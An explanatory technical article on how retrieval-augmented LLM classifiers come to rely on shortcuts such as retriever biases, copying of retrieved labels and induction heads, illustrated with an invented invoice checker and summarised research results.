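# Shortcut reliance in retrieval-augmented LLM classifiers

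## How a retrieval-augmented classifier works and what counts as a shortcut

A retrieval-augmented classifier assigns inputs to categories using a large language model and a store of earlier material. When a new input arrives, the system looks up related records or pieces of knowledge, puts them into the model's prompt next to the input, and takes a label from the model's output. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used one to code news reports of protests and political violence. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, used another to sort banking queries and multilingual books. Part of the appeal is that nobody has to train a model, and whoever runs the system can change its behaviour by editing the store.

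The label should describe some property of the input. But the prompt also contains other cues that tend to correlate with the right label, such as the layout of the retrieved records, their existing labels, or the fact that the store held something similar. A model relies on a shortcut when it answers from one of these cues instead of judging the property, and its answers can look just as good on familiar data.

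### From input to label

An invented invoice checker will serve as a running example. A company stores its past invoices, each with the label a clerk gave it, "valid" or "invalid". The label is meant to show whether the company owes the money, meaning that it ordered the goods, received them and has not already paid. The checker has to label each new invoice.

First, an encoder turns the new invoice into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The encoder is a neural network, usually much smaller than the language model. Texts with similar content tend to get vectors that are close together. The stored invoices already have vectors. A retriever that works by comparing such vectors is called a dense retriever.

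Next, the retriever fetches the *k* stored records closest to the input. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, write this step as

$$\mathcal{C}_q = \operatorname{TopK}_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in\mathcal{D}}\; s(x_q, x_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the store, $x_i$ is a stored input with label $y_i$, $x_q$ is the new input, and $s$ is a similarity score. A common choice for $s$ is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two inputs' vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The score doesn't use labels, which Mishra and colleagues attach only after retrieval. It reflects the property being judged only to the extent that similar texts happen to share it.

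The number *k* is usually small. Mishra and colleagues tuned it on development data and chose 8, 10 and 20 for their three datasets. *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) fixed it at 8 for table rows. Its main experiments needed no encoder because they measured distance directly on the columns, adding the squared differences between numbers and a penalty of one for each mismatched category.

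The system then assembles the prompt. A simple template, such as the one for news articles in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), starts with an instruction that lists the permitted classes, then gives each retrieved article with its class, and ends with the new article, its class left blank. In practice, prompts often include more. Mishra and colleagues add information about the source of the text and order the examples from most to least similar. Wang and colleagues also put the most similar example first but omit the retrieval distances, so the model has to infer how similar each example is to the new text.

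Finally, the model returns a label. In the formulation that Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, share with most later work, the answer is the candidate with the highest probability given the examples and the input:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y\in L}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; P_\theta(y \mid x_q,\, \mathcal{C}_q)$$

$L$ is the set of possible labels, and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. Wang and colleagues read the label probabilities directly from the tokens that spell the labels. Mishra and colleagues have the model write a short reply and extract the label from it. In both cases, $P_\theta$ is the probability that a word follows a prompt. In the invoice checker, it is the probability the model assigns to "valid" as the next word, not the probability that the company owes the money.

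Retrieving the nearest records can make a model more accurate than showing it random labelled examples. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) reported that the language model GPT-3's accuracy on one sentiment test ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random draws of examples. They then had GPT-3 label film reviews with three examples each. Accuracy averaged about 88% with random examples, 92% with the nearest neighbours under a general-purpose encoder, and 93.4% with the nearest neighbours under an encoder tuned on sentiment data. This kind of retrieval has since been a standard way to choose examples. In *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 22 papers on it and found that most select examples whose language is similar to the input's.

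### Learning from the prompt

The model in the invoice checker was never trained on the company's invoices. It adapts to the examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) called this ability in-context learning and demonstrated it with GPT-3. The model doesn't retain the examples after it labels an invoice, and each new invoice gets a new prompt.

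Researchers still do not fully understand the mechanism. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that running a transformer block (the repeating unit of these models) with examples in context is mathematically equivalent to running it without them on slightly altered weights. On this account, a prompt acts like a small, temporary round of training, so a model can presumably learn the wrong rule from a prompt, as it can from training.

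Brown and colleagues worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset could easily exploit spurious correlations. They considered prompting advantageous partly because it makes the model less likely to learn an overly narrow distribution. Retrieval loses some of that advantage because the *k* nearest records are a narrow sample by design.

A model can also draw more than one lesson from a handful of examples. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes eight simple tasks in which the answers in the prompt are all the same, or run in sequence, while the correct answer to the test question breaks the pattern. A model can continue the pattern or do the task. OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, mostly continued the pattern, and on letter counting it stayed near 0% correct throughout its pre-training. The 32-billion-parameter version did the task more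 often, though it could suddenly lose this ability between one stage of pre-training and another. These were toy tasks without a retriever, but much the same ambiguity arises in an invoice checker whenever all the retrieved invoices have the same label.

### Retrieving examples and retrieving knowledge

Besides labelled examples, the store can hold knowledge about the labels themselves. In the system of Wu and colleagues, a strong model writes this knowledge once, using only the list of labels and a description of the task. Its definition of "Computer Science" mentions computation, algorithms and software. It also writes boundary rules for pairs of labels that are easy to confuse, for instance that work on algorithms belongs under computer science and work on circuits under electrical engineering. To classify a text, the system retrieves the most plausible labels with their definitions, plus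 a few relevant rules, and a small model of 3 or 4 billion parameters chooses among those labels. The framework in *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) retrieves similar rules but derives them from a classifier's past mistakes, which requires labelled data. Of the rules its developers sampled, 87.3% met their criteria for correctness and usefulness.

For the invoice checker, an example would be an old invoice marked "invalid", and a piece of knowledge would be the rule that an invoice for goods nobody ordered is invalid. The example gives the model much more opportunity to use a shortcut, because the model has to infer which of the invoice's many features led to the label, whereas the rule states the relevant one.

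However, supplying a definition does not guarantee that the model applies it. Mishra and colleagues tested this by shuffling a codebook, the document that tells human annotators what each category means, so that every definition stood under the wrong label. A model that applied the definitions would change its answers accordingly. Without any retrieved examples, Mistral-7B followed the shuffled definitions for 10.8% of protest reports and kept to the original labels for 55.8%. On sentences from party platforms, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%, and most of the remaining answers matched neither. Llama-3.3-70B did somewhat better on a smaller sample of protest reports, following the shuffled definitions for 24.5% and keeping to the original labels for 57%, but it followed the shuffled definitions for none of the 200 platform sentences. These results are direct evidence that familiar label names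 can outweigh the written definitions, at least in these models. The test is harsh, though, because a human annotator might well take a mismatched label and definition for an error in the codebook.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network scores well on new pictures with the same placement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the experimenters move the shapes, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

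Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by sorting decision rules into nested sets. Of all possible rules, only some fit the training data. Of those, only some also work on new data from the same source, and the rest overfit. Of the rules that work on this new data, only some keep working when the data change in a systematic way. A shortcut is a rule that works on new data from the same source but fails after such a change, whereas the intended rule works in both cases. People decide which rule is intended, so in the star and moon case someone has to specify that the classifier should use shape.

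A shortcut needs a surface cue, a feature that can go along with the label without making it true. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such cues in text classifiers, looks for surface patterns that recur across examples but are not logically necessary for the task, and sorts them into lexical, structural and relational ones. The invoice checker offers at least three:

- **The layout.** If most of the invalid invoices in the store came from one crude template, the template predicts the label.
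- **The labels of the retrieved invoices.** The model may simply repeat the label of the invoice that looks most like the new one, which is the copying effect.
- **The existence of a match.** If the company mostly deals with regular suppliers, an invoice that resembles nothing in the store is suspicious, and the model may treat any match at all as a sign of validity. This is the matching-record cue.

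None of the three establishes whether the company owes the money. An invoice from an honest new supplier has no match in the store, while a duplicate of an invoice the company has already paid matches the original very closely.

Geirhos and colleagues wrote about networks that learn a rule from their training data. A prompted model can also pick up a rule from the examples in its prompt. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, therefore divide shortcuts by origin. "Instinctive" shortcuts are preferences from training. The model may favour common words as labels, or associate words from the subject area with a particular label whatever the examples show. "Acquired" shortcuts come from the examples in the prompt, as when a certain word, writing style or position in the text happens to coincide with one label. In the invoice checker, a general preference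 for the word "valid" would be instinctive, while a rule that crude templates mean "invalid", picked up from eight retrieved invoices, would be acquired.

The line between instinctive and acquired shortcuts is not sharp. Song and colleagues count sensitivity to the order and format of the prompt as instinctive because it appears whatever the examples contain. They also think that instinctive shortcuts can help a model acquire others from its examples. The distinction is still useful because it suggests where to look for the cause of a shortcut. Editing the store can remove an acquired shortcut, but an instinctive one will remain when the examples change.

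Whether larger models are safer is disputed. Song and colleagues report several studies in which larger models were more prone to shortcuts, possibly because they are better at learning any mapping their examples contain, including a bad one. The OLMo3 results suggest the opposite. Neither body of work covers the strongest models of 2026, so extrapolating to them from either would be rash.

### Why accuracy cannot tell the two apart

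Accuracy depends only on the labels a classifier outputs. A rule that judges the property and a rule that reads a surface cue can therefore differ in accuracy by at most the share of test items they label differently. If all the invalid invoices in a test set use crude templates and all the valid ones use tidy templates, a checker that reads only the template and a checker that establishes what the company owes will both score perfectly. Adding more invoices with the same pattern will not distinguish the two checkers.

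In a retrieval-augmented classifier, a cue that runs through the stored records probably runs through the test inputs too, because both often come from the same source. Wang and colleagues, for example, followed the ordinary practice of splitting each dataset at random and using the training part as the store. Mishra and colleagues removed stored texts that also appeared in the test data. This stops the model from looking up the answer, but it doesn't remove shared layouts or habits of wording.

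The problem is older than language models that learn from prompts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers retrained the same model several times, changing only details such as the random seed. The resulting models scored nearly the same on the usual measure but behaved differently under stress tests, which use deliberately altered data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) addresses the same problem by defining the smallest stress test needed to decide between two candidate models.

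In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning improved accuracy but barely improved how well the models followed the supplied definitions. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of three datasets, and the standard score rose in all six combinations. When they shuffled the definitions, the fine-tuned models stuck to the original labels 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. Adherence to the supplied definitions clearly improved in only one combination, by about two points. Anyone looking only at the standard score would have concluded that the models had become better at applying the codebook.

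If a shortcut and a judgment predict the same labels, a high score is not evidence of either. As a cautious default, Geirhos and colleagues recommend crediting a network with a high-level ability only when a shortcut cannot adequately explain the result, but they add that networks can acquire such abilities. To find out which rule the invoice checker follows, someone has to test it on invoices where the two rules disagree, such as a genuine bill on a crude template or a fraudulent one on a tidy template.

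## Why retrievers return records that look alike

A retriever scores records by their similarity to the input, and two invoices can be similar in many ways unrelated to whether the company owes the money. Researchers have measured which kinds of similarity affect the score most, but mainly in search systems where a short question retrieves passages, so their results apply only partly to classifiers.

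### How a retriever scores a record

A dense retriever represents each text as one vector. Its encoder produces a vector for every token (a word or part of one) and then pools them, either by averaging them all or by keeping just one. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies newer retrievers adapted from large language models, which typically keep the last token's vector. The score is usually the cosine similarity of the two texts' pooled vectors. Subject, wording and any traces of layout left in the text all affect this one number, so a high score does not show what the two invoices have in common.

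Lexical retrieval works without an encoder. Its standard method, BM25, adds up a contribution from each word $t$ that the input $q$ shares with a stored record $d$:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(t)\, \frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the record $d$, and $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ is larger for words that few records contain. The length of the record is $|d|$, the average length is $L$, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and the formula lowers the scores of long records.

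BM25 misses a match when two texts express the same thing in different words, which is the main reason for using dense retrievers. But it is no better than they are at matching records on the property being judged. If one supplier's template contains unusual boilerplate, BM25 gives those rare words a heavy weight and scores all the invoices on that template as similar, whether or not they are valid.

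### A near twin with the opposite label

Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per invoice: one for the template, one for the goods, and one for whether the company ordered them. Real encoders produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them have a clear meaning. The new invoice uses the company's most common template and bills for office chairs that nobody ordered.

| Invoice | Template | Goods | Not ordered | Correct label | Cosine with new invoice |
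|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New invoice | 3 | 2 | 1 | invalid | |
| Record A: same template, chairs, ordered | 3 | 2 | −1 | valid | 0.86 |
| Record B: other template, chairs, not ordered | 0 | 2 | 1 | invalid | 0.60 |

The retriever ranks record A well above record B, although record A has the opposite label and record B has the defect that matters. With *k* = 1, the retriever would give the model only a valid invoice. Record B would rank above record A only if the encoder gave the order much more weight relative to the template, so that the numbers in the "not ordered" column grew from 1 to about 1.65 in size.

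In software, a vulnerable function and its patched version can look nearly the same. Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, embedded 3,789 vulnerable functions and their patched versions with five code models. The average cosine between a function and its patched version ranged from 0.977 to 0.999, depending on the model. These values are weaker evidence that a retriever would confuse the two than they seem, because retrieval depends on ranking and some encoders give almost any two texts a high cosine. But *Locate, Then Reason* (2026), which deals with compiled programs, provides evidence about ranking by citing earlier work in which a similarity search returned patched functions as vulnerable ones. Developers train such a search to keep versions of the same source code close together, so a patch that changes a few instructions leaves the function close to the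 original.

### Short, early and literal matches

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) contains the most careful tests of what dense retrievers respond to. The researchers started from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia passages in which annotators have marked facts as relations between entities, and turned each fact into a question, such as when a certain architect was born. For each kind of bias, they built 250 questions, each with two documents that both contain the answer but differ in one surface feature. They compared the retrievers' scores for the two documents using a paired *t*-test. The *t* value is the average score difference divided by its standard error, and here anything beyond about 1.97 in either direction is statistically significant.

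All six main retrievers favoured literal matches. When the question used the short form of a name, they scored a document with the same short form higher than one with the long form, with *t* values from 13.3 to 17.2. The average gap was roughly one standard deviation of the differences, which is large for a change of name that doesn't alter the facts.

Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, repeated the tests with 200 pairs per bias and six retrievers, five of them the same. Of the 24 combinations of retriever and bias, 21 were significant. The table gives the average size of *t* and the strength of the rank correlation between the score and the feature. (The *t* value for literal matches follows from their overall average of 8.72.)

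| Bias | Document that scores higher | Average *t* | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The answer sentence without the rest of the text | 15.6 | 0.36 |
| Literal match | The one that repeats the question's wording | 8.9 | 0.43 |
| Position | The one with the answer at the start | 5.3 | 0.11 |
| Repetition | The one that mentions the subject more often | 5.2 | 0.21 |

Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the brevity bias to pooling. A single vector has to represent the whole document, so unrelated sentences dilute the signal from the relevant one.

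Position bias appears to come mostly from training. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models on documents with the relevant passage at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Each model came to favour the position it was trained on, and training on an even mix of positions reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87%. They interpret this as shortcut learning in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. Training rewards any feature that separates matching from non-matching texts, which includes position if relevant passages usually come first. The retriever can therefore apply its own shortcuts before the language model sees any examples.

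The biases are worst in combination. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote a foil document that names the subject twice, adds one sentence about it and never gives the answer. They paired it with a document that contains the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Random scoring would put the document with the answer first half the time. The six main retrievers did so in 0.4 to 2.4% of cases, and two more elaborate ones, ColBERT v2 and ReasonIR-8B, in 7.6% and 8.0%. Most of the retrievers did score the document with the answer higher when the two were otherwise alike, but the surface features counted for more. When the researchers added a false answer to the foil, GPT-4o models answered less accurately with that document than with no document.

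This test is deliberately extreme. Unlike the test's queries, a classifier's query is a whole record, about as long as the stored ones, so a bias toward short texts may well be weaker. Goyal and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced each question with a passage that a language model had written to answer it, and the correlation between score and document length fell by 56%. The same reasoning doesn't extend to literal matching, because two invoices from the same template share far more exact wording than a question shares with a passage.

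### Do records group by syntax or by flaw?

*GraftyVul* (Ram, Horner and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison closest to classification. Its system takes a vulnerability from real software and rebuilds it inside an unrelated open-source program, often in another programming language. Each of the 212 resulting programs shares a flaw with its source but little of the surrounding code. If an embedding captures the flaw, each program's embedding should be close to that of its source.

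The researchers embedded every item twice, once as raw code and once as a summary written by a language model. The summary describes how the flaw works, the operation where it causes damage, and the program feature that contains it. They measured separation with the AUC, the probability that a related pair has a higher cosine similarity than an unrelated pair, where 0.5 is chance. Recall@10 is the share of programs whose source is among the ten nearest candidates.

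| Embedding method | AUC, raw code | AUC, summary | Recall@10, raw code | Recall@10, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.628 | 0.939 | 1.9% | 46.7% |
| Cohere | 0.606 | 0.875 | 2.4% | 35.8% |
| Titan | 0.797 | 0.929 | 22.2% | 41.0% |

The nearest candidate was the right one for at most 6.1% of programs with raw code and 16.0% with summaries, against 0.47% by chance. Two encoders built for code, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, fell below chance on raw code, with AUCs of 0.382 and 0.406. Embeddings of raw code group programs mainly by language and syntax. On the summaries, plain word counts beat both neural encoders. The choice of input seems to matter more than the embedding method.

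When functions were written in the same language, raw code separated pairs that do the same job from other pairs slightly better than summaries did (0.913 against 0.855). Across languages, summaries did better (0.989 against 0.903). A company whose store holds a single codebase is closer to the same-language case.

A bigger obstacle to using these summaries in a classifier is that they describe flaws the researchers already knew about, while a classifier has to decide whether a flaw exists. A model would have to do much of that classification itself to write such a summary for new code. The test also compares flawed programs with other flawed programs, so it doesn't show whether summaries would distinguish a vulnerable function from its patched version.

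### Expected answers and writing style

Retrievers built on language models can also score a passage higher because it contains an expected answer, even if it doesn't address the question. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers on factual questions. For a question about someone's citizenship, one passage said the person was a citizen of an unexpected country, and the other said the person had died in the expected one. Only the first passage is about citizenship, yet the second scored higher in 36.6% of cases with DPR, an older retriever, and in 65.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest one tested. The more strongly a retriever's underlying language model favoured the expected answer, the more the score tended to shift toward the passage that contained it.

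The researchers used one-sentence passages and kept only questions on which the model already favoured the expected answer, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary searches. The results are only indirectly relevant to classification. An invoice from a famous firm might retrieve records that fit what the encoder associates with that firm, but the experiment did not test anything like this.

The style of the input has a more obvious effect. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning and measured how often the top five passages still contained the answer. This measure fell by 16.7% on average with Contriever and by 13.3% with ModernBERT Embed. Informal wording caused the largest single drop, 40.4%, with Contriever on one dataset, while polite wording caused an average drop of only 6.5%. The relevant passages mostly moved down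 the ranking instead of disappearing. With typing errors, for example, Contriever's results fell by 22.2% for the top five passages but by only 12.0% for the top hundred. A classifier that shows its model eight examples would still leave out a record in twentieth place. Li and colleagues found that newer retrievers adapted from language models cope better with misspellings, though synonyms still disrupt them.

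Style is only one of several influences on which records a retriever returns. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark of 40 embedding models, found that general-purpose embeddings capture writing style less well than most models built to capture it. Style probably matters most when the stored records are otherwise much alike, as a company's invoices are.

### A sample chosen for resemblance

The examples in the prompt are therefore far from a random sample of the store. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) measured how similar retrieved records can be. They studied how to choose which language model should answer a question, using records of how well each model had done on similar questions. They used two collections of questions drawn from well-known benchmarks. Of the 100 nearest neighbours of a question, 95.5% came from the same benchmark as the question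 in one collection and 97.3% in the other.

When the researchers removed that benchmark from the store, a single other benchmark supplied most of the neighbours, 78% in one collection and 84% in the other. It was rarely the benchmark with the most useful records. Choosing a model by nearest neighbours then did no better than always using the model that performed best overall. However, the neighbours did not always share the question's answer format (multiple choice or free text). Only 76% did in the first collection and 59% in the second.

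As a result, some cues hardly vary within the invoice checker's prompts. If all eight retrieved invoices use the same template, the prompt has no example of a different template with the same label. If some of the eight are valid and others invalid, the template cannot explain the difference. But if all eight are invalid, every feature they share fits the label perfectly, and the model cannot tell from the examples alone which features are the reason for the label and which are coincidental.

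Cues that vary among the examples can match the labels by chance. With four valid and four invalid invoices, an irrelevant feature that each invoice has with probability one half has a 2 in 256 chance, or about 0.8%, of matching the labels perfectly in one direction or the other. With 100 independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is $1 - (127/128)^{100}$, or about 54%. Real features are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but eight examples are too few to reliably rule out every false rule.

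Resemblance has another advantage besides the accuracy gains that Liu and colleagues measured. Two stored invoices that are identical except for the order number and the label would show the model what matters much better than two random invoices could. An ordinary retriever is not designed to select such pairs, because its score ignores labels, although developers can train one to select useful records instead. Whether the model sees both invoices or only the one with the wrong label depends on what the store contains and on small differences in the score.

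## How the labels of retrieved examples become the answer

The labels of the retrieved invoices can help the model work out what the company means by "invalid", or the model can simply repeat one of them as the checker's answer (the copying effect). To separate the two effects, researchers change the labels of the examples and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

### Repeating the label of a near twin

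Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, named the copying effect and tested it by placing an exact copy of the test input among the examples, with either the right label or the wrong one. They then counted how often the model returned the copy's label. The task was to label customer reviews as positive or negative. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, returned the copy's label 90.8% of the time when that label was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, the rates were 94.2% and 81.7%.

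The figures for wrong labels are more informative, because a model that classified the review by its content would usually return the right label anyway. GPT-J labelled 84.4% of these reviews correctly when given randomly chosen examples, so if the copy had made no difference, it would have returned the wrong label about 16% of the time instead of 74%. The scoring method may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers compared the probability the model assigned to the review after each label, and a text that has already appeared after one label probably becomes much more likely after that label again.

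The labels of examples can affect the answer even when the examples are only similar to the input. In another test, Lyu and colleagues took sentences from a large text collection and gave them random labels. GPT-J's accuracy on the reviews was 73.2% without any examples. It rose to 77.8% with sentences picked at random, but fell to 62.1% with the sentences most similar to the review.

Copying a retrieved label can be reasonable. A person who sees the same review marked "negative" might accept that label too. In the invoice checker, however, an exact copy in the store can be a reason to give the opposite answer. If the company has already paid the first invoice, its stored label "valid" is correct, but the new invoice is an invalid duplicate.

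Similar tests on models newer than GPT-J and GPT-NeoX also show a strong effect. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) studied hosted classification models that estimate the probability of each permitted label. Most of the tests used a model called Jev. On easy items with three correctly labelled examples, Jev was right about 92% of the time. Its accuracy fell by 2.9 points when Bodner gave one example a wrong label, by 11.4 points with two wrong labels, and by 38.2 points with three. On two other sets of items, three wrong labels lowered accuracy by 49.5 and 60.6 points.

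Some of this loss might come from the missing correct examples rather than the wrong labels, so Bodner also tested deleting examples instead of relabelling them. The loss was 27.6 points smaller when all three examples were deleted than when all three had wrong labels, so most of the harm in that comparison came from the wrong labels. The loss was 20.2 points larger when the three examples shared the same wrong label than when their wrong labels differed.

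Six other hosted models were also vulnerable, including one that OpenAI built on its 2026 model gpt-6-luna. When 30% of the labels in the store wrongly named an easily confused class, these six lost 12.6 points on average, and Jev lost 7.0. Wrong labels also hurt gpt-6-luna when Bodner used it as an ordinary chat model, though only on one dataset.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that open models differ widely in whether they copy an answer from an example in the prompt. The prompts define made-up word endings and show some combinations of them. For instance, a prompt gives the endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", shows the form for "big one", and asks for "big many". The model can combine the two relevant endings, or it can copy the ending from the closest example and get the answer wrong. Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer,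 eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not. This task is easier to get right than most classification tasks, because the prompt states the rule.

### Attention heads that match and copy

Part of the mechanism can be seen in the model's attention heads, the transformer components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of them, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and something like A appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely to come next. In a classifier's prompt, A is the text of a stored invoice and B is its label, so when the new invoice resembles the stored one, the head raises the probability of the stored invoice's label.

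Researchers identify these heads by repeating a sequence of $N$ tokens and measuring where each head attends during the second copy. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens and computes a head's induction score in this way:

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\,t+1}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that the token at position $i$ gives to the token at position $j$. The $t$-th token of the second copy is at position $N+t$, and position $t+1$ holds the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A score near 1 means the head attends almost entirely to that following token. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

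A high score shows what a head attends to, but not whether the answer depends on it. Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, tested that by cutting connections inside real language models. They describe three steps:

1. The model gathers the meaning of each text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:".
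2. It merges that meaning into the label token that follows.
3. At the colon after the new text, it attends to the label tokens whose merged content is similar and copies from them.

With four examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 68.55% accuracy on six text classification tasks. Cutting the connections from the label tokens to the final colon, where the model gives its answer, lowered accuracy by 10.22 points, while cutting the same number of random connections lowered it by 0.06. Removing the examples lowered it by 17.90 points. The direct route from the labels to the answer therefore accounts for more than half of the accuracy gained from the examples.

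More than half of the heads that attended to the labels copied from them almost at random rather than favouring the correct ones, which pushes the answer toward the most common label in the prompt. This fits Bodner's finding that wrong labels do more harm when they agree. A prompt with seven "valid" invoices and one "invalid" one therefore favours "valid" somewhat, even if the new invoice most resembles the "invalid" one.

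Induction heads are only part of the explanation. In *Reading Without a Reader*, disabling the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in three models but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the feed-forward block in the same layer, which contains no attention heads, had at least as large an effect. Yang and colleagues found that silencing the heads that favoured the copied answer made that answer less likely, but the model still preferred it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) concludes that another group of heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, contributes more to in-context learning. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that copying cannot explain how a model produces a correct label that none of its examples has.

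### Why random labels often do little harm

This seems to conflict with a well-known result. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples' labels with random ones, and accuracy hardly changed. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, with two scoring methods each, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels usually lowered accuracy by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification tasks. Accuracy was still much higher with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

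Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and what format to use. The model then relies on what it learned in training. For example, it already associates praise with the word "positive", so it doesn't need sixteen correct labels to learn this.

Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for retrieval. First, Min and colleagues chose their examples at random, so few of them closely resembled the test input. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison, random labels again did little harm with random examples but lowered accuracy significantly with the nearest ones. Second, with two classes, about half of the random labels are still right, and the wrong ones do not form a consistent alternative rule. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J's classification accuracy fell by nearly 10 points.

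*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) draws the same distinction between random labels and flipped labels, where every "hate" becomes "non-hate" and vice versa. Random labels test whether a model can ignore noise, while flipped labels test whether it can learn a rule that contradicts its training.

Model size seems to affect whether a model can learn flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, models as large as GPT-3 could eventually adopt a flipped rule, while smaller ones kept to the usual meaning of the labels. Cho and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the merging step, which partly cancels the wrong information when a text and its label conflict. They infer that this happens less in larger models because text and labels share less of the internal representation.

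Model size doesn't cleanly determine whether a model learns flipped labels, though. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* found that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned them on some tasks. In *Learn to Select* (2025), reversing the labels of selected similar examples also had a substantial effect on Qwen2.5-7B, and the effect was larger for classifying sentiment than for telling subjective from objective sentences.

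Mishra and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on retrieval-augmented classifiers, because they kept the retrieved texts fixed and changed only the labels. On reports of political violence, Mistral-7B had a weighted F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) of 0.774 with correct definitions and correctly labelled examples. Its score fell to 0.455 when they reassigned the examples' labels but kept the correct definitions. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.806 to 0.430.

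The examples could also make a model follow new definitions that it had otherwise ignored. When Mishra and colleagues shuffled the definitions but left the examples unchanged, Mistral-7B's average score against the new definitions was at most 0.025. After they relabelled the same examples to match, it rose to between 0.485 and 0.704, depending on the dataset. Changing the invoice checker's written policy may therefore have little effect unless its operator also relabels the stored examples.

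### A vote without a language model

If the labels of the examples largely determine the answer, perhaps the language model is unnecessary. The nearest-neighbour vote is a way to find out. It returns a label computed from the retrieved labels alone. In the distance-weighted version, each example votes for its own label with a weight of one divided by its distance from the input:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{c\in L}{\operatorname{arg\,max}} \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \frac{1}{d_i}$$

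Here $d_i$ is the distance of the $i$-th retrieved example and $y_i$ is its label. Suppose the nearest example is at distance 0.1 with label A, and two others are at distance 0.5 with label B. Their weights are 10, 2 and 2, so A wins by 10 to 4, whereas a simple majority vote would choose B. If the nearest example were further away, A would still win until that distance reached 0.25, where the labels would tie at 4.

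An exact copy has a distance of zero, and dividing by zero is impossible, so Wang and colleagues let only the exact copies vote in this case. Their rule therefore always repeats the label of an identical example, which is the most extreme case of the copying effect. For example, the vote would always accept a duplicate of a valid invoice.

The choice of weights can also change the answer. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) describes a vote that weights each example by its similarity instead. If the three examples above had cosine similarities of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.90, B would win this vote by 1.80 to 0.96. Weighting by inverse distance, with distance defined as one minus the cosine, would give weights of 25, 10 and 10, and A would win by 25 to 20.

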